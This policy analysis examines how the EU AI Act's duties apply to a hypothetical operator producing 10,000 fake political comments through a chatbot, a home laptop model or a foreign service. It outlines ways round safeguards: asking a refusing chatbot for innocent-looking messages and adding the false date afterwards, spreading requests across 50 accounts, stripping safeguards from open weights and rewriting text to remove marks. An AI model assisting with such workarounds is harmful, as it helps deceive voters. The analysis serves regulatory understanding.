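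If the operator acts as a private person, the Act does not cover him. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, points out that malicious individuals can therefore escape punishment unless they are later caught under criminal law. It calls the exemption understandable, because checking how people use AI in private would require large-scale surveillance. The exemption makes little practical difference to the operator. He will not label his comments either way, and the authorities have to find him before they can punish him under any law.

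### A leading chatbot

The operator first tries a well-known chatbot built on a model above the threshold. The model's provider must have tested it for manipulation before release, dealt with any risk it judged unacceptable, and kept assessing the risks afterwards. An American provider has the same duties as a European one and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The chatbot's provider must mark generated text, although the code on marking exempts passages as short as a single comment.

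If the chatbot refuses the original request, the user can ask for innocent-looking messages and add the false date himself. He can also spread the work over 50 accounts and 30 days, so that he needs fewer than seven comments per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

But he now has to open and maintain 50 accounts, possibly with separate phone numbers or payment cards, and each account is another chance to make a mistake. An analyst who discovers one account may be able to find the others through shared wording, payment details or connection data, and the provider can then close them all. He can start again with new accounts, but that involves the same work and risk.

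### A small open-weight model at home

The operator next downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but it does not have to test whether the model writes fake comments. If the model has a free and open-source licence, the developer also does not need to prepare technical documents for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer that released the model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to meet the copyright and summary duties.

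The developer may still have trained the model to refuse such requests. But people who have a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and some share the altered copies online.

The Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the operations used in the original training. For this model, that threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Further training on 100 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10^18, about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a change has made a model more likely to produce deceptive text, though the rule sensibly spares a provider's duties for a small company that trains a model to answer questions about tram timetables.

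The one-third rule is only a guide. The Commission's underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so officials could make an exception for an altered copy with dangerous abilities. They would still have to find out who altered it, and a model this small would probably not count as a systemic risk.

Once the model is on the operator's laptop, no provider can see his requests or close his account. The duty to mark text falls on providers of finished systems, and he has built his own system with a short script. If a comment averages 40 tokens and the laptop generates 40 tokens a second (both invented figures), he can produce all 10,000 comments in under three hours.

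A small model can write stiff or faulty Slovak, and if he does not speak the language, he needs someone to check it. A larger open-weight model would probably write better but needs more expensive hardware. He could rent that hardware, but the company that owns it would have billing records.

If a larger model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, its provider must test it for systemic risks, even if it releases the model under an open licence. This duty does not affect the models that people who misuse them can already download.

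### A foreign service with no EU presence

The operator could also pay for an online service run by a company with no staff, property or representative in the EU. If that company offers its model to customers in the EU, it has the same duties as any other provider. If it clearly excludes the EU market, the Commission does not consider it the provider when someone else builds the model into a product for Europe, and the company that sells that product takes on the duties.

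Neither rule helps much if the operator also lives outside the EU. His comments reach the EU, but the model may never enter the EU market because he buys the service in his own country. 高 notes that the Act also applies to foreign providers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the output. Voters reading comments probably would not count as such use, and even if they did, the operator could remove a mark by having another model rewrite the text.

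Where the law does apply, the AI Office can fine the company or order it to withdraw its model from the EU market. A company with nothing in Europe has little reason to pay, and losing a market where it has few customers is not much of a threat. A Chinese or American company with large European sales has much more reason to comply, because it could lose those sales.

National authorities, which oversee many of the duties on deployers, are also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as the single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

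A foreign AI service may record everything that the operator of a misinformation campaign asks for. European investigators can use those records only if the company or its government cooperates, and that government may be funding the campaign.

### What the duties can still achieve

A safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. The Elcano Royal Institute explains that lawmakers wanted the Act to add friction, or obstacles that make people less inclined to misuse AI, since other laws already punish much of the resulting harm. It rates the Act's coverage of disinformation as only partial. Friction works best on people with little patience or skill. Someone angry about a local referendum who wants 50 fake comments by this evening may give up if a chatbot refuses, but a paid operator has time to look for another model.

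Many operators also seem to choose the easiest tool. OpenAI has found covert campaigns on its own service, even though the people running them could have used open-weight models. But a company can report only the misuse it sees, so these cases don't show how many operators run models on their own computers. DC Weekly is somewhat better evidence, because outside researchers identified its use of an OpenAI model from text the site had published. However, the site switched to AI in 2023, when open-weight models were weaker.

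The benefit of safeguards depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards on leading services stop 40 operators. If 30 of them switch to a model they run at home, the safeguards prevent 10 campaigns, but if only 10 switch, they prevent 30. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share who switch. The user who planned a campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused, but one determined user does not show what most would do.

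When an operator uses a model through an account, the provider's records can also show investigators what he requested, when and in which languages. Investigators can match the requests with published comments, find other fake accounts and warn the platforms before polling day. If the operator runs the model on his own computer, the best record may be there, and investigators have to identify him before they can search it.

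Most of this benefit comes from monitoring after release. The Code requires its signatories to do this monitoring, but a law that required only tests before release would produce no record of the operator. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and examine honest customers' conversations too.

Testing before release offers more protection when a leading model can do something that people spreading misinformation can't do with a model on their own laptops, such as hold thousands of persuasive conversations with voters at once. If the provider held that model back, election offices and platforms would have some time to prepare before someone released an open-weight model that could do the same.
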